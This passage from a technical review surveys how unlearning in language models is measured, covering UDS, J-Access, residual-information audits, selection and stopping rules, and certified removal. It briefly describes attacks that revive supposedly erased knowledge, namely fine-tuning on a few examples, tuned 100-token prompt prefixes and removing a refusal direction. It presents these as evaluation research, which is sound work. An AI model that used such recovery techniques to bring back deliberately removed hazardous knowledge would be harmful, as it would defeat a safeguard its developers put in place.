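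Among models with a forget quality above 0.01, the correlation with revival was only +0.18. This group matters most, because developers can rule out the other models with the output test alone. The correlation may be lower partly because scores within the group span a narrower range, but a developer choosing among these models would face the same narrow range.

A correlation across finished models also does not show that training a model to lower the score would reduce recovery. These models were trained with other losses, and when Song and colleagues trained against J-Access itself, recovery increased.

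For individual facts, Song and colleagues found that none of the scores they took before the attack reliably predicted which answers would revive. The best predictor was the probability of the answer, with an AUROC of only 0.582. J-Access reached 0.555, or 0.504 when they fixed the direction of the prediction in advance. Adding J-Access to the output and membership-inference scores improved the prediction by 0.0002.

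Their explanation builds on Hong and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning by fine-tuning leaves stored knowledge in place. If unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, fine-tuning on a few authors would reopen it for all of those facts, and the order in which answers return would depend on incidental details of the attack. J-Access would measure how firmly the route is blocked, which is a property of the whole model.

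This is a problem for steering training fact by fact. A training run might give extra weight to facts with high scores and leave alone those that appear clean. If the scores do not predict which facts an attacker can recover, that run chooses where to focus almost at random. A rule that decides separately for each fact when to stop unlearning has the same problem. At most, J-Access could inform a decision about the whole model, such as whether to unlearn harder.

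However, this argument is incomplete, because the experiment tested which facts return, which is not quite the same as which facts the model still holds. If revival is largely luck, a per-fact score could be right about what the model holds and still predict revival badly. The experiment does not settle whether revival is largely luck or the score is wrong about what the model holds.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

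Both lenses translate a hidden state into words by a fixed rule, so they can miss information that the network's own later layers could use. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which avoids this problem by using the original model to process the hidden states. UDS copies hidden states from another model into the original and measures how much worse the original then predicts the answer.

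The first stage copies states from the retrained reference, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the answer's tokens. The average drop in the answer's log-probability at layer $l$, written $\Delta^{(1)}_l$, shows how much the original knows at that layer that the reference does not. UDS keeps only layers where the drop exceeds 0.05. The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's states and gives $\Delta^{(2)}_l$. The score for one answer is

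$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{(2)}_l/\Delta^{(1)}_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l},$$

where the clip sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model's states are as unhelpful as the reference's. High is therefore good, the reverse of J-Access.

One of Lee and colleagues' examples tests a model unlearned with IdkDPO on an author who writes "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference's states lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while the unlearned model's states lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. Over all layers, UDS was 0.209. On the same scale, the logit lens gave 0.801 and showed the answer as completely erased from layer 7 to layer 13, although the original model could still use states that the lens could not decode.

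In OpenUnlearning's test, UDS separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it with an AUROC of 0.971, ahead of the truth ratio (0.947) and the logit lens (0.927). This is a weaker test than the one using Kaleem's frozen-layer models. A more informative check used models trained without 10 or 50 per cent of the forget set. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the UDS scores were 0.153 and 0.496 respectively, so the score is roughly proportional to the share of the forget set left out.

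UDS and J-Access agree fairly well. Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between them across unlearned models, negative because the scales run in opposite directions. One method decodes words and the other swaps hidden states, so their agreement is less likely to be an artifact of either technique. But they use the same benchmark and the same two end points, so they could share any errors that come from those.

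Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer with a high UDS could skip relearning tests, because the score changes little when a model relearns the forget set for one epoch. This shows that the score is stable, but they do not test whether it predicts how many answers return. Song and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Gradient-difference models with a UDS of 0.97 had a revival rate of 0.025, against 0.800 for those with a UDS of 0.34. RMU models with a UDS of 0.99 had a revival rate of zero, against 0.695 for those with a UDS of 0.17. Both comparisons use groups from the two ends of the scale, so they provide little evidence about models in between. Song and colleagues also give no utility figure for the RMU models, so the absence of revival could be due to general damage to the model.

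Because UDS scores each answer separately, it looks better suited than J-Access to steering unlearning fact by fact. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions had an average UDS of 0.624, while every other question type stayed below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a "yes" but is unrelated to an answer such as a book title. Nobody has yet shown that these per-answer scores predict which answers an attack will recover.

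Clipping also prevents UDS from detecting over-suppression, because a model scores 1 whether it matches the reference or has far more destructive states. A developer without a retrained reference can still run the second stage alone. This ranked 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (a correlation of 0.994), but it did not show the reference's level.

### Residual knowledge in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure something different, namely whether hidden states reveal that a passage belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be the yes-or-no answer, $B$ the original model's hidden state and $U$ the unlearned model's. The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ is the number of bits that $B$ provides about $Y$. Goel and colleagues split it, and its counterpart for $U$, into a shared and an unshared part:

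$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^{U}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}.$$

They use the shared part $I_\cap$ to measure residual knowledge, and $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$, the part only the original model holds, to measure what unlearning removed. To estimate $I_\cap$, they train one simple classifier on each model's final hidden layer to predict $Y$, with a penalty whenever the two classifiers disagree. The better the pair predicts $Y$, the more information the models share. The estimate is a lower bound because a simple classifier can miss information. As with Kaleem's probes, a high value is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a low value is that it was removed.

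On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08, while the retrained reference had 0.002. Goel and colleagues then attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning them on a few harmless examples and by deleting from their hidden states a direction linked to refusal. Across three model families, the association between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for the deleted direction. For a strong membership-inference score, the corresponding ranges were 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44.

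It isn't entirely clear whether these figures are correlations, as the table presents them, or regression coefficients, as the text describes them. The regression estimates residual knowledge from attack success, but a forecast would need to do the reverse. The figures still support a positive link between residual knowledge and attack success.

The audit also ranks methods differently from J-Access. RMU has the least residual knowledge of the five methods that Goel and colleagues tested, yet its median J-Access was 0.88. A difference in layers may explain much of this, since RMU scrambles a middle layer and Goel and colleagues read only the last one, above the edit. The two scores also measure different things. Deeb and Roger point out that membership tests check whether a passage was in the training data, while preventing misuse depends on whether the model knows the fact.

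### Fine-tuning can teach as well as reveal

A successful attack is evidence of residual knowledge only if the attack did not supply that knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that attacks can add information to a model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. This significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions. Phi-1.5 cannot have known anything about the invented authors, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. An unlearned model would improve in the same way, and an evaluator without a control would mistake the improvement for residual knowledge.

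Prompts can also inject information. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that brings out the forgotten answer when placed before a question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. With the string, the model answered 55 per cent of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly, and writing down that many answers takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. The string therefore has room for the answers, although it is hard to see how it could contain most of them when the attackers tuned it on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore also overfitted a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and tuned a string on that copy. This string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, with no unlearning involved. They recommend that evaluators state how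 much information an attack could inject and hold attackers to a fixed budget.

The objection does not explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an RMU model that Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4. Five examples from outside the forget set could hardly have taught it that much biology. However, the measured recovery also depends on the test format. In Feng and colleagues' own fine-tuning attacks, accuracy recovered when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for NPO.

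Deeb and Roger designed their test with this problem in mind. They count a fact as removed only if the unlearned weights would be the same had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Their relearning test is valid only if fine-tuning on one set of facts would not help a model that knew neither set answer questions about the other. They also fine-tune the original model on the same facts and report the unlearned model's accuracy as a share of the original's. That ratio would stay above zero even if no knowledge were left, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

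The more direct safeguard is to attack the retrained reference as well, as Song and colleagues did, and count only what the attack recovers from the unlearned model beyond what it recovers from the reference. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies the same correction to image classifiers, because a network that never saw a class can often learn it quickly from general visual features. Many unlearned models remained easier to re-teach than the matched retrained one on two small-image benchmarks, but on a third, Tiny-ImageNet, more were no easier to re-teach.

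A control attack corrects for what the attack itself teaches the model, but a small recovery can still mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how far accuracy rose from its level after unlearning. Versions that unlearning had barely changed showed almost no rise, since they had little to regain. Versions whose general abilities had collapsed also recovered little, because they could no longer answer most questions on any topic. The version unlearned with RMU, which had changed how the model handled the target topics without destroying its other abilities, regained 27 percentage points. A developer who minimised the rise in accuracy would therefore prefer either of the first two kinds of version to the RMU one.

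## Using evaluation scores to choose a method or a checkpoint

Choosing among finished models is the mildest way to optimise a diagnostic's score, but the chosen model's score will still usually overstate how well it has unlearned. A model can score best because it retains little of the targeted knowledge or because of measurement luck.

### How much of a winning score is real

Suppose there are 100 candidates. Each has a true amount of residual knowledge $R$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the diagnostic reports $S = R + E$, where the noise $E$ is also standard normal and independent of $R$. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the lowest of 100 standard normal draws is on average about 2.5 below the mean, so the best score is about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 below the mean. The winner's expected residual knowledge follows from

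$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s,$$

which is $s/2$ when the two variances are equal. The winner's true residue is therefore about 1.8 below average, so half of the apparent gain is noise and half is real. More candidates still help. With 10,000 of them the best score is about 5.4 below the mean and the true residue about 2.7 below.

Noise of this kind is fairly harmless. The developer gets a better model than a random pick would give, and can measure how much better by retesting the chosen model on fresh questions, where it will score about 1.8 below the mean instead of 3.5.

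Systematic flaws in the diagnostic are worse. Suppose that the diagnostic misses knowledge in five of the 100 candidates, which lowers their scores by 5 regardless of how much knowledge remains. The best score is now about 6.6 below the mean and almost always belongs to one of those five, but that candidate's true residue is only about 0.8 below average. The best score is nearly twice as far below the mean as before, while the real gain is less than half as large. Measuring again with the same diagnostic would not reveal the problem, because the same five would score low again.

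### Forgetting only the familiar phrasings

Yang and Yeung found a flaw of this second kind in a selection rule that looks close to ideal. They used nine small open models from five families, with five random seeds each, and call each of the 45 model-seed combinations a cell. In every cell, they taught the model four invented facts to forget and four to keep, then applied four or five unlearning methods at four strengths each, producing 820 candidates across all cells. They also retrained a matched reference model on the same stream of text without the facts to forget.

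The rule is to pick the candidate whose predictions are closest to the reference's. It fails because researchers usually measure closeness on the phrasings that appeared in training. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that this rule rated adequate and tested them on new phrasings. The loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which means the answers were roughly 17 times as likely as they would be if the facts had never been learned. Kaleem misread the 2.82 figure as over-suppression.

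This happened because the unlearning losses used the same phrasings as the selection rule. Gradient ascent, NPO and a method that trains the model to copy the base model's predictions on the forget set mostly changed the answers to the questions they trained on. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the candidates from these methods still gave the facts when the questions were reworded. Two methods that edit the weights more directly made the model forget the facts across phrasings, but did more damage to facts it was meant to keep.

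This also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Yang and Yeung report that methods which restore the model's earlier behaviour end up about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO do, but they measure closeness on the trained phrasings. One of the restoring methods, which copies the base model's predictions, later produced no candidate that passed their stricter test.

### A screen for models that still know

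To catch such candidates, Yang and Yeung built a screen that needs no retrained reference. It uses phrasings that no training loss contained, and for each fact it computes how far the candidate's loss has moved from the base model's:

$$\Delta = \text{loss}_{\text{candidate}} - \text{loss}_{\text{base}}.$$

The screen does this for the four forget-set facts and for 16 similar invented facts that no model learned. If the values for the forget-set facts are significantly lower, the screen rejects the candidate because it retains some information about them.

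Comparing a model's loss on forget-set facts with its loss on never-learned facts separates forgetting from general damage. For example, unlearning might harm a candidate so that its loss rises 3 nats above the base model's on never-learned facts, but only 0.5 nats above it on forget-set facts. The candidate seems to have forgotten the forget-set facts if it is compared only with the base model, but relative to its own loss on never-learned facts, its forget-set loss is still 2.5 nats too low.

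The number of candidates matters here too, because a screen applied to 20 models has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. The correction that Yang and Yeung use requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 before the screen can reject even the most suspicious model. With four forget-set facts and four never-learned ones, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to order them, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. That version of the screen could not exclude any model, however much the model remembered, and it excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 orderings, and the screen excluded 498 candidates. A developer who tries more candidates therefore needs more never-learned facts, which are easy to add because no model has to be trained on them.

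The screen did well on models with known contents, rejecting the model from before unlearning in all 45 cells and accepting the retrained reference in 44. Passing it is still weak evidence of unlearning, because only 28 per cent of the 322 candidates that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Certification from outputs alone can also miss suppression, as it did in some of the cases where Yang and Yeung lowered the answers' token scores but left the knowledge intact.

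The screen also assumes that a forgotten fact should look like one the model was never trained on, which is false if the model can partly infer the fact from what it keeps. On TOFU, the retrained reference has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forget set, because it can imitate the style of the answers. Comparable new questions have a loss of about 8, which even the retrained reference does not reach. The screen rejected all 16 candidates with every seed.

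### Limits that the retrained reference fails

A screen can only rule candidates out. To certify those that remained, Yang and Yeung first set two fixed limits of 0.5 nats. One applied to the loss on the facts the model should keep. The other applied to a round-trip test, in which they retaught the candidate the forgotten facts and measured how far its predictions on other text then differed from those of the model before unlearning. If unlearning had removed only the facts, reteaching them should return the model to its original state, while any collateral damage would remain. Only three of the 820 candidates met both limits and passed the screen.

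The retrained reference met all the conditions in only one of 45 cells, so failing them does not show that a method is bad. The model before unlearning had forgotten nothing, but its typical loss on the facts to keep was 1.2 nats, so it met that limit in only four cells. It also failed the round trip in 31 cells, because re-teaching it facts that it already knew moved its predictions by more than 0.5 nats. A developer who selected models by these limits would have rejected almost every good one.

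The recalibrated test bases its limits on how much retrained models vary. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times for one model in each family and measured how much the copies differed on individual facts. The 90th-percentile gap, which serves as the tolerance, was between 0.82 and 2.92 nats, depending on the family. A candidate now has to pass the screen, come within that tolerance of the reference on the forgotten facts, and stay within it on both kinds of damage, measured relative to the model's performance before unlearning.

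Thirty-eight candidates passed this test, in 15 of the 45 cells. In the other 30 cells no candidate passed, so the test selects no winner rather than the least bad candidate. The count depends heavily on the tolerance. The Qwen family, whose retrained copies differed most, supplied 29 of the 38, and applying the strictest tolerance to every family leaves four.

In those 15 cells, the recalibrated choice was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on new phrasings, while the choice by closeness on trained phrasings was 5.17 nats away. Yang and Yeung point out that this is not a fair comparison, because the recalibrated test selects partly on the distance that they then report. A fair one would need another set of phrasings. The 5.17 figure doesn't have this problem, and it is more useful because it shows how far from the reference a standard rule's choice can be. The recalibrated test also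 needs a retrained reference, so it is more useful to researchers studying selection than to a developer for whom retraining is impractical.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

Even with an accurate score for forgetting, the developer must trade it off against damage. One candidate may forget more and another may keep more, and then neither is plainly better. Kaleem handled this by comparing only checkpoints that met the same conditions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, instead adjust each finished model until all of them retain about the same amount. They mix its weights $\theta_u$ with the weights from before unlearning, $\theta_0$:

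$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u.$$

The mixed model is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the unlearned one at $\alpha = 1$. The evaluation uses the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the retain-set score above a chosen share of its original value, and then compares the mixed models on the forget set alone.

Their score is extraction strength,

$$ES = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|},$$

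where $|y|$ is the length of the true answer and $k$ is the smallest number of its opening tokens that someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7.

Mixing changes the scores most for gradient ascent. Without it, the gradient-ascent models score near zero on both the forget set and the retain set, because unlearning has ruined them. On TOFU's 10 per cent task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.83 before unlearning. After mixing, it was 0.10 for gradient difference, 0.37 for NPO, 0.49 for gradient ascent and 0.75 for RMU. Wang and colleagues also tune hyperparameters on these mixed scores, choosing, for example, a retain weight of 2 for gradient difference and 20 for NPO. They conclude that well-tuned methods derived from gradient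 ascent can compete with newer ones.

However, retention in that comparison was only roughly equal, with the methods keeping between 85 and 95 per cent of the original score on the retain set. When Wang and colleagues added temperature scaling to another variant of gradient ascent, its forget-set score fell from 0.28 to 0.07, but its retain-set score also fell, from 0.78 to 0.69. Some of the improvement in forgetting may therefore come from retaining less.

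Testing only on the original question wordings can also mislead the choice of method. With the smaller Phi-1.5 model on the 5 per cent task, gradient ascent had the lowest extraction strength of six methods on the original questions (0.30) but the highest on paraphrases (0.23, about the same as before unlearning). Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to overfitting.

A developer who selects this way should also release the mixed model, since the winning score is for that model. It is closer to the original weights than the unlearned model was, which may be a drawback. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers closer to their original weights relearned more easily, and a developer could not predict this from extraction strength.

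### Choosing the score

Wang and colleagues compared how well each score's value before an attack predicted its value afterwards across many models, and chose extraction strength because it did best. *OpenUnlearning* tests 12 scores more broadly on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The first part of the test measures faithfulness, which is the AUROC with which a score separates the 30 models that learned the forget-set facts from the 30 that did not. To keep a score from succeeding on surface form alone, some models in the first group learned the facts as paraphrases or biographies, and some in the second learned wrong answers or celebrity biographies.

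The second part, robustness, uses about 400 unlearned models. One test stores the weights with only 4 bits each, which adds no information, so a score that had reported successful unlearning should not suddenly report knowledge. Another fine-tunes the model on the forget set for one epoch and compares how much the score rises with the rise in a retrained reference:

$$\text{relearning robustness} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{rise in the retrained reference}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}}\right).$$

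If the reference's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the result is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model retained more of what it was meant to forget than its low score indicated. The tests exclude models that lost over 20 per cent of their utility and models that did not count as unlearned under the score itself. The overall figure is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

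| Score | Faithfulness | 4-bit weights | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation (share of answer tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

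The truth ratio is the best at telling the two groups of trained models apart and among the worst at predicting relearning. A score can therefore be accurate on models that have not undergone unlearning and still be a poor basis for choosing between unlearned models. The relearning column is hard to interpret, though, because a low value may mean that the score failed to detect something or that most of the unlearned models were bad, and the filtering leaves a different set of models for each score.

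*OpenUnlearning* shows the effect of choosing settings with a score that treats less remaining knowledge as always better. It ran 27 tuning trials for each of eight methods and kept each method's setting with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. It then ranked the tuned methods twice, once on the same two quantities and once with a privacy score added. The privacy score measures how closely a model matches the retrained reference under membership inference, so both over-suppression and remaining knowledge lower it.

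| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall without privacy | Overall with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Gradient difference goes from first of the eight methods to last. The retrained reference scores only 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, which combine to about 0.47, so six of the eight methods score higher than the model they are supposed to imitate. The published table gives the reference 0.58 in both rankings, which appears to be the value with privacy included. Some of the poor privacy results may come from the tuning rather than the methods, since an NPO setting that forgot less and matched the reference better would not have been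 selected.

*OpenUnlearning* leaves the privacy score out of the tuning because computing that score requires a retrained reference model. It defends tuning on the forget set because those are the examples to be erased, unlike a test set in ordinary machine learning. This is reasonable up to a point, and the benchmark does score paraphrases. But the developer still has to choose using scores that have no floor below which suppression counts as excessive, so they reward over-suppression.

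### Doing without the retrained reference

One way out is to estimate where the floor should be. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, start from the base model as it was before fine-tuning, which never saw the forget set and is often public. They compare the probabilities that it and the unlearned model give to the key words of the forget-set answers, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Call this distance $D_f$. Some of it is legitimate, because the unlearned model has also learned the retain set. To estimate that part, they measure the same distance on questions that nobody trained on, $D_v$, and subtract:

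$$D_{\text{corrected}} = D_f - \min(D_v, D_f).$$

The final score is the p-value of the corrected distance. It is near 1 for the retrained reference and near 0 for a model before unlearning, as it should be. There was one outlier in 200 simulated comparisons with a real retrained reference on Phi-1.5.

The metric is much less useful for choosing between methods. Miao and colleagues applied it to six methods, and every result was close to zero. On the smallest forget set with Phi-1.5, the model before unlearning scored 0.000052 and the six methods scored between 0.000044 and 0.000080. On the largest with Llama, the best method scored nearly 700 million times as high as the model before unlearning, but its p-value was still only about $10^{-42}$. The distance also ignores direction, so a low score could come from a model that remembers the answers or from one that makes them too unlikely. Miao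 and colleagues recommend building such metrics into unlearning algorithms, but a score that is right at both ends of the scale can still give a developer almost no guidance in between.

### Testing the score on retrained controls

The alternative is to do a few retraining runs, use them to check the score, and then apply the score to methods that need less compute. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, make this a fixed rule for membership inference. They fine-tuned models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 records, 200 of which they later wanted the models to forget, and retrained from the same base model on the other 800. The membership score measures how well the 200 records can be distinguished from a comparison group outside the fine-tuning data, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The audit uses the score only if the retrained models' average AUROC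 is between 0.45 and 0.55.

With ArxivMIA, a benchmark of paper abstracts, the retrained models scored 0.474 and 0.473. With BookMIA, which uses passages from books, they scored 0.122 and 0.257. Those models had never been fine-tuned on the forget set, so the low scores had to come from a measurement error. BookMIA's comparison records come from different books from the forget set, and the score reflected that difference. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison group for one model from the same pool as the forget set, its score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the low scores, and only for one model, but it shows how large the error can be. A developer who picked the candidate closest to 0.5 on the original benchmark would have rejected the correctly retrained model. Testing the base model would not have revealed the problem either, since it scored about 0.46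 before any fine-tuning.

Passing the gate makes a score usable, but a candidate must also come within the same band, move the forget-set loss at least half as far as retraining does, move the retain-set loss by no more than a fifth of that distance, and raise perplexity by no more than 10 per cent. On ArxivMIA, the retrained model met every condition with all three seeds, but no tested setting of the three unlearning methods did. This result covers only small models trained through low-rank adapters, so it does not show that the methods can never pass.

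Using the membership score alone would have given a very different answer. One method alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. At four of its seven tested strengths, the average score fell within the band around 0.5, but perplexity on the retain set had risen by a factor of at least 12.7, and in the worst case about 49 million. These models could barely predict any text, so their scores no longer separated the records.

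Averaging over seeds also hid failures in individual checkpoints. For one gentler setting of the same method, average loss and perplexity met the conditions, but only one of the three checkpoints met both, and none passed the membership test. Gulati and Wunder therefore judge every checkpoint separately, because a developer releases only one.

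## Using evaluation scores to decide when to stop

An unlearning run produces a series of checkpoints, and the developer has to release one of them. A stopping rule ends the run when a monitored score reaches a set level. Such rules have been proven to work only for a narrow class of models, but that case shows what a score needs before a developer can safely use it to decide when to stop.

### A stopping rule with a proof

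Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, begin with a strict definition of success. Unlearning and retraining both involve chance, so each produces a range of possible models. Removal is certified at level $\epsilon$ if, for every set $T$ of models,

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{unlearned model} \in T)}{P(\text{retrained model} \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

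With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.105. Because $T$ can be any set, the guarantee covers every diagnostic, including future ones. Any result an evaluator computes from the model is about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. A slightly weaker version lets the bound fail with a small probability $\delta$.

Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Training finds the weights $w^*$ that minimise a loss, which includes a penalty on large weights and a random linear term. When somebody asks for a deletion, the developer takes one step,

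$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the deleted examples' share of the gradient and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The step lands near the minimum for the remaining data, though usually not exactly on it. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the size of the leftover gradient shows how far off the step was.

The developer does not need a retrained model to bound this error. Each deletion adds a computable amount to a running total,

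$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\|X\|\,\|H^{-1}\Delta\|\,\|XH^{-1}\Delta\|,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of remaining examples and $\gamma$ limits how fast the loss's curvature can change (1/4 for logistic regression). The developer may continue with these cheap updates as long as

$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma\epsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\log(1.5/\delta)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random term. Once a deletion would push $\beta$ over this budget, the developer retrains from scratch. For $\delta = 10^{-4}$, $c$ is about 4.4, so $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$ give a budget of about 2.3. If every deletion adds 0.01, the model can absorb 228 of them.

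The random term is essential, because even a tiny leftover gradient can reveal information about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which each training example has its own weight. If unlearning leaves that weight small but not zero, anyone who sees it can tell that the example was in the data. The random term hides leftover gradients up to the size of the budget, but it lowers accuracy. On a scene-recognition task, a model that could handle more than 10,000 deletions was 83.3 per cent accurate, compared with 88.6 per cent for an ordinary model.

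The proof requires a convex loss. With the penalty on large weights, such a loss has exactly one minimum, so a zero gradient means the developer has found the weights that retraining would give. A neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is close to zero. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly is already near such a point for the retain set before any unlearning, so it could pass the same test without having forgotten anything. Guo and colleagues say that their method does not support non-convex losses. They apply it to deep networks whose features come from public data, but certify only the final linear layer. Their method therefore cannot remove a fact that a language model has stored throughout its weights.

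Within its domain, this score is an upper bound on the error, so a low value proves that little of the deleted data remains visible. The diagnostics for language models don't provide such a bound. The score is far above the true leftover gradient, so the developer retrains sooner than necessary, which wastes computation but doesn't leak any deleted data.

### An audit that can only find failure

A few newer methods have certificates for non-convex losses. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) tests such claims by experiment. The auditor sets aside some batches of data as canaries, adds a random half of them to the training set, trains a model and then unlearns that half. Using only the unlearned model, the auditor guesses which canaries had been in the training set. Guesses that beat chance reveal a leak, and after many repetitions the number of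 correct guesses gives a lower bound on the true $\epsilon$.

Suppose that there are four batches. There are six ways to choose the two that go into training, so after perfect unlearning the auditor names the right pair one time in six. Now suppose that the auditor names it in all of ten runs. With 95 per cent confidence, the formula that Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive gives

$$\left(\frac{e^{2\epsilon}}{e^{2\epsilon}+5}\right)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad \epsilon \approx 1.33.$$

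The auditor can reject any claim that $\epsilon$ is 1.33 or lower. Even a perfect record can't support a stronger conclusion here, so proving a larger leak requires more batches or more runs.

If the guesses are no better than chance, the lower bound is zero. That could mean unlearning worked or the auditor's attack was too weak to find the leak. The bound also depends on how large the batches are and how many guesses the auditor has to make. The audit can therefore detect unfinished unlearning but cannot confirm that unlearning is complete.

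On images and Shakespeare text, the certified methods had very small lower bounds. Uncertified methods, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, often had bounds above 50 or 60. Since $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, a guarantee at that level would be worthless.

A developer cannot use this audit on a checkpoint in the middle of a run, because it tests a whole procedure and requires training many models and running unlearning on them. It could still help if the developer first applies it to a smaller model. If a plan such as "200 steps of gradient ascent" fails there, that is a reason not to try it on the larger model.

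### Early empirical rules

For neural networks, researchers have mostly compared the forget set with data that the model never saw. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, unlearned passages of 200 tokens by gradient ascent and used two scores to decide when a passage counted as forgotten. To measure extraction likelihood, they cut the passage at each position in turn, let the model continue, and averaged the share of ten-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the real passage. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. A passage counts as forgotten once both scores are at or below their averages on unseen text.

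This rule needs no retrained reference, but the average score on unseen text may be a poor substitute for one. Jang and colleagues took their passages from 16 domains, including code and software licences. Licences resemble one another, so a model that never saw a particular licence could still predict much of it. Suppose such a model gets 60 per cent of the tokens right, while the average on unseen text is 30 per cent. Unlearning would then continue until the licence's score fell to 30 per cent, half of what retraining would give. The rule also has no lower limit, so a passage with a score of zero counts as forgotten.

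*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) introduced SCRUB, which trains a copy of a classifier to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. SCRUB is designed to end with a high error on the forget set, but an unusually high error can reveal which examples somebody asked to delete. The paper therefore added a rewinding version, which saves a checkpoint after every epoch and goes back to an earlier one. The developer measures the final model's error on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the forget set, then releases the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to that value. For example, if the final model misclassifies 45 per cent of the forget set but only 20 per cent of the new examples, a checkpoint with a forget-set error of 21 per cent is a better choice than the final one.

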